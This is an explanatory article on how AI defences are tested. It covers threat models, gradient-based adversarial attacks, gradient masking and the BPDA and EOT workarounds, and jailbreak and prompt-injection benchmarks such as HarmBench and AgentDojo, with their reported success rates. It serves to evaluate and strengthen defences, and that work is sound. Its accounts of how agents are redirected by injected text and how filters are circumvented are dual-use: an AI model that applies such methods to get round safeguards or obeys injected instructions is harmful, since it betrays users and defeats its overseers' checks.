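# Threat models and adaptive attacks in the testing of AI defences

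## What a defence claims and what an attack can test

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave. For example, a survey by NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, describes how researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. A defence is any change to a model, or to the system around it, that is meant to stop attacks from succeeding. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach a chatbot and extra training that makes the chatbot refuse them. Researchers test a defence by attacking it, and much of the difficulty is in working out what the test has shown.

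An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint to see, which changed an image classifier's answer to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

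Two further attacks arose with language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its developer forbids. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes one that presents a request for dangerous chemistry as research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, the victim is usually the user. A third party plants text in data that the model reads, and the text makes the model act against the user's wishes. For example, an email assistant might open a malicious message and follow its instructions to forward the user's mail to the attacker. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

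### The parts of a threat model

Nobody can test a claim that a model is secure unless the claim specifies the attacker. A threat model does this by stating the conditions under which the defence should hold. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It helps to split capabilities into abilities (what the attacker can do) and budget (how much of it they can do). In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) add whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A threat model then has five parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities, budget and place in the order of moves.

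An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular wrong answer. Getting a classifier to call a cat anything but a cat is easier, in principle, than getting it to call the cat a dog, so a defence that prevents the cat-to-dog error may still allow other errors. In malware detection, the attacker often wants only to make a malicious program pass as harmless, and may not care whether harmless programs are flagged.

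Abilities are the moves open to the attacker. Much of the research on images allows only small changes to a picture the attacker did not choose, and Gilmer and colleagues object that this restriction does not match real security problems. Their example is a pirate who must get a stream of a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. With an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser), an attacker may be able to edit a page the agent will read but not type into the user's chat.

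The budget limits how far the attacker can take those moves by capping the number of queries to the model, the amount of computation and the size of the change. The perturbation budget is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows, under a stated measure of distance. Limits on computation deserve some suspicion. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computation, arguing that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is far less secure than a cipher that no existing computer can break.

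Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit first, the attack amounts to a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train a model to handle them. If the defender commits first, as a company does when it releases a model, the attacker can build inputs around the finished model, and the defender has no fixed distribution to train on.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivial to falsify. Suppose the designers of a classifier don't say how much of a picture an attacker may change. A critic can replace a photo of a panda with one of a gibbon, get the answer "gibbon", and claim to have broken the classifier. The designers can answer every serious attack by saying they never had that attacker in mind, so no experiment could settle whether the classifier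 is robust.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) makes a claim precise enough to test. The defence rewrites a user's prompt according to a rule before the language model sees it. The paper distinguishes an attacker who does not know there is a defence, one who knows that prompts pass through a defence but not which rule it applies, and one who knows the rule and can optimise against it. It expressly claims no robustness against the third. The evidence is modest because the experiments replay fixed jailbreaks, which, as the paper acknowledges, directly test the defence only against an attacker who is unaware of it.

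### Access and Kerckhoffs' principle

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the model and its defence, including the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Some systems return a score for every possible answer, which gives the attacker more information than systems that return only the final text or label. NIST uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its parameters.

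Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial system, but testers assume it because an attacker with full knowledge can do anything an outsider can. Robustness to white-box attacks therefore implies robustness to black-box attacks, but not the reverse. Outsiders can also get around their limited access by training a substitute model, crafting adversarial examples against it with full access, and trying those on the real target, often with success.

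The assumption has a long history in cryptography. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The one now named after him is that everything about a cipher except its key should count as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). If an enemy steals the cipher machine, its owners only need to change the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

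Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions, provided the attacker knows how the defence draws them. A fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. By the same standard, the hidden rule in *AlcaTRAz* would be a legitimate secret only if its operator could easily switch to a new rule and attackers could not infer the current one from the model's answers.

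### Worst-case loss and projected gradient descent

For an image classifier, a threat model can become a formula. The worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{X}}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an original picture and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from $\mathcal{X}$, the distribution of pictures on which the model has to work, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. The defended model is $f$. The attacker's altered picture is $x'$, its distance from the original is $\mathcal{D}(x,x')$, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. Because the maximum is inside the average, the attacker picks the most damaging permitted change for each picture separately.

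A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of pictures on which an ideal attacker succeeds. The robust accuracy is the remaining share, which the model still classifies correctly under attack.

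In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put a minimisation in front of this expression, so the defender chooses the model's parameters to make the worst case as mild as possible. The nesting matches the order of moves, with the defender settling on a model before the attacker looks for the worst $x'$ against it.

Finding the true maximum would mean checking an astronomical number of pictures, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs towards higher loss. In the notation of Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, slightly adapted, each step for the pixel-by-pixel budget is

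$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_B\Big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}L(f(x_i),y)\big)\Big)$$

The picture after $i$ steps is $x_i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i}L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. The set $B$ contains all pictures within $\epsilon$ of the original, and $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ moves any picture outside $B$ to the nearest point inside it. In the example above, a step of 2 would raise a pixel from 107 to 109, and the projection would return it to 108. The attack starts from a random point in $B$ and repeats the step, typically hundreds of times.

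Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single large step from the original picture, which made one network misread 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, though with a much larger budget than in the panda example. They attributed the damage done by faint changes to many small effects adding up. Changing one pixel slightly has little effect on the network's output, but a picture has thousands of pixels, and the attack changes them so that their effects all shift the output in the same direction.

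Mądry and colleagues tested the search by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained on attacked pictures, and it does not carry over to defences that distort the gradient, an effect called gradient masking. The method also transfers poorly to language models, where the attacker must swap whole words or word fragments and cannot make small changes to them. Nasr and colleagues find that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable and generally recommend searching over wordings directly.

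### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, but for 80 of them some change within the budget would fool it. If a tester's attack finds such a change for only 5, the tester will report a robust accuracy of 95%, when the true figure is 20%.

A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, because anyone can check the altered picture. When an attack fails, there may be no harmful change to find, or the search may have missed it. Suppose a defence classifies 100 pictures correctly, but 80 of them have a harmful change within the attack's budget. An attack that finds such changes for only 40 of the 80 gives a robustness figure of 60%. A better attack could lower that figure, but no attack within the budget could bring it below 20%. A test therefore gives an upper bound on robustness for the inputs tested.

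In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true worst-case loss and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack. With errors counted as 1, the obscurity in the example is 0.80 minus 0.05, or 0.75. They found gaps nearly as large in published work. PixelDefend, which cleans up a picture before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the original evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, had originally scored only 47% on the same image set with the same budget, but the team could not establish a lower figure for it. Anyone comparing the two defences by their original scores would probably have chosen PixelDefend, the weaker one.

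Testing on more pictures shrinks the sampling error, which can go in either direction, but it does not correct for a weak attack. A weak attack on a million pictures yields a precise robustness figure that is still too high. Random trials are also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion. A mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robustness, but existing proofs generally cover only a specific set of inputs, and they often take too much computation even for networks of modest size.

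### Static and adaptive attacks

How far the reported figure exceeds the true one depends on the attack. In a static attack, the tester replays, unchanged, inputs that were fixed before the defence was known, such as a stored list of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against one particular defence, within that defence's threat model. A published attack program run on its default settings falls somewhere between the two. It computes new inputs against the model being tested, but its objective and settings were chosen with other defences in mind.

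*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on AI agents by their success rate, the share of attack goals that the attacker reached. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the most successful static attack on each defence averaged 21.7%, and the most successful adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. The static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure a subset of 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so selection may account for part of the gap. Nasr and colleagues found a much wider gap when they tuned attacks to 12 defences of language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority.

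An attack described as adaptive may still be a weak test of a defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences against adversarial examples that they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had run adaptive attacks. Often the designers had reused an attack built to defeat an earlier defence without reworking it for the new one.

A test can make a defence look stronger than it is when the attack stays within the threat model but fits the defence too poorly to reveal the weakness, as with the search that found 5 vulnerable pictures out of 80. A test can also mislead when the attack falls outside the claim. Somebody who can retrain the language model behind *AlcaTRAz* might well get it to answer forbidden questions, but the paper states that the defence does not address this kind of retraining, called fine-tuning. Anyone planning to rely on the defence should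 know about such a success, but it would not be a break, which is a demonstration that a defence fails under the threat model it claimed. Reporting it as a break would make the defence look weaker than it is.

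## Attack libraries and what a score against them shows

Building an attack for a particular defence can take days, so testers usually begin with attacks others have already written. An attack library is a reusable collection of such attacks. CleverHans and similar packages contain programs that compute new attacks on whatever model the tester supplies. AutoAttack combines four such programs into a fixed test, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by the result. Libraries for language models and agents mostly store text, such as harmful requests, ready-made jailbreaks, or tasks with a slot for an injected instruction.

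### Collections of attack programs

CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are software packages with ready-made versions of published attacks. The tester supplies a model, some labelled pictures and a perturbation budget, then picks an attack and its settings, such as the step size and number of steps for projected gradient descent. The program searches for changes that make the model misclassify the pictures and returns the altered versions. The tester runs the model on these and counts how many it still classifies correctly.

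A tester can choose the wrong attack or the wrong settings. A library's default settings come from work on earlier defences, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on them even for the best attacks. An attack may need a different step size or loss when a defence changes the model's architecture or training. Libraries work better as a starting point for a person, or now an AI agent, to build an attack for the specific defence.

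Attack libraries also test the model in isolation. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) count 31 defences against altered inputs in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, all of which either filter the inputs or improve the model's performance on attacked ones. The researchers object that a real system may have other protections, such as monitoring that notices thousands of odd queries, and that a defence can be useful without making the model itself nearly perfect.

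### AutoAttack

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to take the choice of settings away from the tester. The tester supplies a classifier, labelled pictures and a budget, and AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance and returns a single robust accuracy.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. The step starts at twice the perturbation budget, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, the search resumes from the best picture found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area.

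These two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model computes that probability from raw scores called logits. When the gaps between logits are very large, the computer rounds the probability to 1 and the gradient to 0, and the attack has nothing to follow. Multiplying every logit by the same large number can cause this without changing any of the model's answers. The other version therefore uses a loss that ignores the scale, the difference of logits ratio:

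$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{s_{\text{wrong}}-s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{1st}}-s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the logit of the correct label, and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong ones. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 10, 7 and 4, with the correct label on top, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has a higher logit than the correct one. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn.

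Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Square Attack is a black-box attack that tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries, guided only by the model's scores. Because it uses no gradients, it may succeed on a defence that has merely hidden them. Using different kinds of attack is important because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, running several nearly identical ones adds little.

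In the original test of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from recent papers, all of them deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer to the same input. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for every model but one. It was lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. A defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which the model's designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation.

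The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only 3 percentage points on small colour pictures, from 47.04% to 44.04%, and moved ahead of several newer defences that had been reported as better. These results are now dated, but they show how weak the published tests had been, since a fixed set of attacks that was not adapted to any of the defences was almost always stronger than what the designers had tried.

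### Combining attacks for each input

An attacker with several attacks can try them all on the same picture and needs only one to work. A tester therefore has to combine the results picture by picture. In this invented example, three attacks run on the same five pictures:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
| 2 | fooled | correct | correct | fooled |
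| 3 | correct | fooled | correct | fooled |
| 4 | correct | correct | fooled | fooled |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

The average over the three attacks is 73%, and the strongest attack alone gives 60%. But only picture 5 survives all three, so the robust accuracy against an attacker who has them all is 20%. In the form that Carlini and colleagues recommend, the calculation is

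$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;c\big(a(x)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is picture $x$ after attack $a$, and $c$ is 1 if the model still classifies it correctly and 0 if not. The minimum comes first, so each picture meets the attack that is worst for it. Reversing the order would pick one attack for the whole set, and the result could only be the same or higher.

The difference can be large. For one defence by Wang and Zhang, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% with the four attacks. The average is 48.8%, but the combined figure is 26.93%. A tester who had run only the cross-entropy attack or only Square Attack would have had little reason to doubt the published figure of 66.9%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists averaging over attacks among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

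### RobustBench and the defences it leaves out

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to models that researchers submit and publishes each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures next to its robust accuracy. The attacker has the same limit for every model, which for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, is a change of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel.

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier because AutoAttack cannot reliably judge them:

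- Classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round the input before processing it. Gradient attacks then have no direction to follow, and the attacks that work without gradients are usually weaker.
- Classifiers that make random choices. Their answer to the same picture can vary from run to run, so the gradients are noisy and even the definition of robust accuracy has to change.
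- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input before they answer. Computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Defences of these kinds often obstruct the standard attacks without making the model much more robust. Some may still work, and the RobustBench team accept that randomness can help. A defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence against it, but its designers have to show that it works in another way, usually by testing it against attacks built for it.

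AutoAttack can overrate even models that satisfy the rules. When somebody finds a lower robust accuracy with another attack, including an adaptive one, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column headed "best known". The two columns often nearly agree. The top model in the paper had 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% in the "best known" column. The gap was much larger for a defence by Xiao and colleagues. Its designers had reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one.

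They had reason to look harder at that model because Square Attack had lowered its robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks had finished, even though Square Attack uses less information than those attacks. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this drop exceeds 0.2 points. The warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds where the other three attacks fail, so a defence that stops all four would not trigger it.

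*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes the opposite complaint, that the test is unrealistically strong. At the standard perturbation budget, simple detectors could recognise AutoAttack's images almost perfectly. This is a fair point about realism, but the images weren't designed to evade a detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both it and the classifier, and the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work against such an attacker.

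### Stored goals, prompts and tasks

A library of attacks on language models has to specify what counts as harm before anyone can measure an attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. One pairs a photograph of a lock with a request for the tools to pick it. An attack method turns each behaviour into prompts, which HarmBench calls test cases. The defended model answers them, and a classifier decides whether each answer carries out the harmful behaviour. In HarmBench, an attack's success rate is the share of test cases that succeed.

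Mazeika and colleagues fixed answer length at 512 tokens (words or word fragments) because they found that length alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. They compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and no attack or defence worked well in every test.

A tester can use HarmBench to replay prompts computed for another model, which is a static attack, or to run the attack program on the defended model itself.

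An attack library for agents also has to supply a simulated environment for them to act in. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and a smaller set of attacker goals, which are paired within each environment to make 629 security cases. In a banking case, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The program inserts the attacker's text into data that the agent will read, then runs the agent with its tools.

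Afterwards, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated bank to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The results are the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker reached the goal. When a tester runs several attacks, a case counts as broken if any of them succeeds, as with the pictures above.

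AgentDojo's main built-in injection is a message telling the agent that it must do the attacker's task before the user's. In the original experiments, the built-in attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once a separate detector screened for attacks. These attacks were generic, and Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at particular defences. A defence tested only on the supplied injections has not been tested against attacks designed to beat it.

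A low success rate can also mean that the agent was not capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. More capable models were often easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones could not complete the task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful check in AgentDojo, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and see whether the agent can achieve it.

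### No stored attack is strongest everywhere

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 jailbreak attacks on six language models with the same 100 harmful goals. The table gives the percentage of goals that four of the attacks reached:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 9 | 44 |
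| DSN | 93 | 97 | 30 | 94 | 13 | 2 |
| SeqBreak | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Code | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 24 |

Despite its name, the Adaptive attack is static in the sense used here, because its prompts were optimised on another model. It reached every goal on three models but only 2% of them on Llama 2. Someone who tested Llama 2 with Adaptive alone would have thought it nearly immune, but DSN, with the same limit of 15 queries per goal, reached 97% of the goals on that model. DSN reached only 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

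SeqBreak, which disguises the harmful request, comes closest to a universal attack, but Code did slightly better on Llama 2, and SeqBreak failed on 40% of the goals on Claude Sonnet 4. SeqBreak was also allowed 36 queries per goal, more than Adaptive and DSN, which partly explains its lead over them. The models tested are now old, and the attacks almost never succeeded in pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models of the time.

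Luo and Han selected five attacks that worked well on undefended models and used them to test combinations of filters and prompt changes. The most protective combination they recommend cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 97.4% on two older models and by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini. They acknowledge that choosing attacks this way may miss ones that target a specific defence. An operator can usefully conclude that the combination works well against those five attacks, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

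### Stored attacks as a first check

A tester learns most from a stored attack when it succeeds. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, studied neural networks that classify items partly by the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers. The attacker can add or delete a limited number of links. The team surveyed 49 published defences and found that virtually none had faced an adaptive attack. The usual test replayed link changes computed against an undefended network.

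The team picked seven popular defences of different types before running any experiments, and built an adaptive attack for each. Measured robustness fell by 40% on average. Under attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network.

The researchers then saved the altered graphs so that others could use them as a unit test, a quick automatic check to run before more elaborate tests. If even one of the saved graphs removes a new defence's advantage, the designer knows the defence is not robust and can skip the work of building an attack. A pass is much weaker evidence, as a defence called SVD-GCN illustrates.

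SVD-GCN replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its main patterns, so most stored attacks waste their allowed changes on links that the simplification removes. Mujkanovic and colleagues scored robustness on a scale where 0 is the performance of a model that ignores the links and 1 is perfect. When the attacker altered the graph after training, SVD-GCN scored at least 0.25 against the graphs saved from attacks on other models, but 0.02 against an attack that favours links likely to survive the simplification. The undefended network scored 0.21 against its own worst attack. The team spent about three days on the first version of the attack on SVD-GCN.

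### Overfitting to a library

SVD-GCN was weak against an attack that the library would not have contained. A defence can also become fitted to the attacks that the library does contain, most directly through training. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples from one attack may learn to defeat that attack's search but remain vulnerable to others. For instance, a weak form of adversarial training can stop the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues by making the gradient near each picture point in a useless direction, even though the harmful pictures still exist. Using the same attack for training and testing will then overstate the model's robustness, however strong the attack was to begin with.

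Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to test a defence of their own. They trained it with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. They reported record robustness to GCG and better resistance to a wide range of other attacks. The second result is more informative because the training had not directly targeted those other attacks.

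Designers can overfit a filter to an attack library without training on its attacks. If a team tests 20 versions of a filter on a library and publishes the one that blocks the most attacks, the published score will probably overstate how well the filter works on other attacks. HarmBench partly guards against this by reserving 410 behaviours for the final test and forbidding anyone to tune a defence on them or on equivalents. But it uses the same attack methods on these behaviours as on those available for tuning, so a filter that has learned to spot the typical wording of those methods could pass the final test and still miss a request disguised in a new way.

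Stored attacks also become less effective as developers train models against them. In Luo and Han's comparison, three well-known jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character achieved none of the goals on GPT-4o, while the same requests without the role-play achieved 7%. This is probably because developers had trained newer models to recognise those characters. On such a model, a low success rate for the old jailbreaks measures little beyond the effect of that training.

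*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found the same with stored conversations meant to expose a particular fault. Within a year of their release, these conversations almost never exposed it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Methods that queried the model and used its replies to improve their prompts still averaged a 45% success rate on that fault across five models.

### What single-turn tests miss

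In HarmBench and many other attack libraries for language models, each test consists of one prompt and one answer. Real attackers can continue the conversation. They can rephrase a refused request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or start with innocent questions and escalate.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Across the models, single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.74% for single-turn attacks and 24.68% for multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 18.10% and 73.35%.

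The ranking of the models changed too. All three of Amazon's Nova models were more vulnerable to single prompts than to conversations. Nova Micro's rate fell from 64.9% for single prompts to 30.9% for conversations, according to SC Media. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would have preferred Gemini 3 Pro to Nova Micro, but Nova Micro did better in the multi-turn tests. Conley and Chang present the comparison as descriptive. They tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add. The single-turn rate also counts prompts, while the multi-turn rate counts attacks within conversations, so the gaps cannot be attributed to the extra turns alone.

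*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), which tests whether models keep to custom rules of behaviour, comes closer to separating the causes. Single prompts made GPT-4o break 0.2% of the rules, and simple multi-turn conversations 0.1%. When another AI system planned the attack and steered the conversation, the figure was 25.1%. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the three figures were 1.8%, 1.7% and 84.4%. In this experiment, extra turns increased rule-breaking only when the attacker used them to plan and respond.

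Prepared conversations can still reveal weaknesses that single prompts miss. *MultiBreak* (2026), a library of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports success rates up to 44.8% higher with six turns than with one. That figure comes from the five categories of harm where single prompts had succeeded least often, so it probably overstates the typical gain.

The advantage of multi-turn attacks may also be confined to a few techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that authorise payments. Forged receipts led to 1 forbidden transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. When attackers claimed authority, the counts were 5 in 18,885 and 13 in 17,666, and other techniques showed almost no difference. Nearly all of the increase came from forged receipts, which a single multi-turn success rate would have hidden, so the paper recommends reporting results separately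 for each technique.

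## How a defence can stop an attack without being robust

The classifiers that RobustBench excludes can stop standard attacks even when they are easy to fool. Projected gradient descent uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to search for images that fool it. Gradient masking shrinks or distorts that gradient without removing those images. The attack then fails to find them and measured robust accuracy rises, but an attacker who uses a different search method can still find them.

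*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of gradient masking that designers build into defences, often by accident: shattered gradients, random gradients, and gradients that vanish or explode.

### Shattered gradients

A gradient shatters when the defence contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or when the defence's computations are numerically unstable.

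A hypothetical classifier takes a single input, a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1. It rounds $x$ to one decimal, giving $r$, and answers "cat" if $r$ exceeds 0.5. The original input is 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so the answer is "cat". With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can choose any value from 0.46 to 0.66. Nearly half of that range lies below 0.55, where $x$ rounds to 0.5 and the answer changes.

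Suppose the attack tries to raise the loss $L = 0.5 - r$. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{dL}{dr}\cdot\frac{dr}{dx}=(-1)\cdot 0=0$$

The second factor is zero because nudging 0.56 to 0.561 or 0.559 still rounds to 0.6. Projected gradient descent moves by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so if it starts at 0.56 it stays there however many steps the tester allows. A random starting point would succeed 45% of the time in this example, but a real picture has thousands of pixels, and changing them all at random rarely produces a harmful combination.

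The attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The derivative of rounding is then 1 and the gradient of the loss is −1, so a step of 0.1 takes $x$ to 0.46. The real classifier rounds this to 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the answer flips.

Athalye and colleagues named the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a defence applies a preprocessing step $g$ and then a classifier $f$, and $g$ changes its input only a little, then

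$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attack runs the real $g$ when it computes the model's answer (the forward pass) and skips it when it computes the gradient (the backward pass). If $g$ changes the input more drastically, the attacker replaces it on the backward pass with a similar smooth function. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the replacement on both passes was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another.

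One of the defences they broke this way was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding's designers wrote a special attack for these inputs, trained the model on that attack, and reported a robust accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt jump from zero to one with a ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. The encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the model had trained against a weak attack.

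### Random gradients

Other defences resize the picture by a random amount, add noise to it, or switch off random parts of the network. The attacker can compute a gradient, but it applies to one random draw, and the gradient for the next draw may point in a different direction. An attack that uses one draw per step keeps changing direction, or finds a picture that fools the model only under the draws used to make it.

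The remedy is to average over the randomness, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). If the defence applies a transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the attack raises the expected loss:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)$$

The attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes the gradient under each and takes the mean. Suppose four draws give gradients of 3, −2, 4 and −1 for one pixel. The mean is 1, so the attack brightens the pixel. An attack using a single draw would move it the wrong way half the time. Each step requires $k$ gradient computations.

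One defence enlarged each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, with 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers tried an attack on a small fixed set of these combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. But expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the combinations at each step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the model got the picture wrong ten times out of ten.

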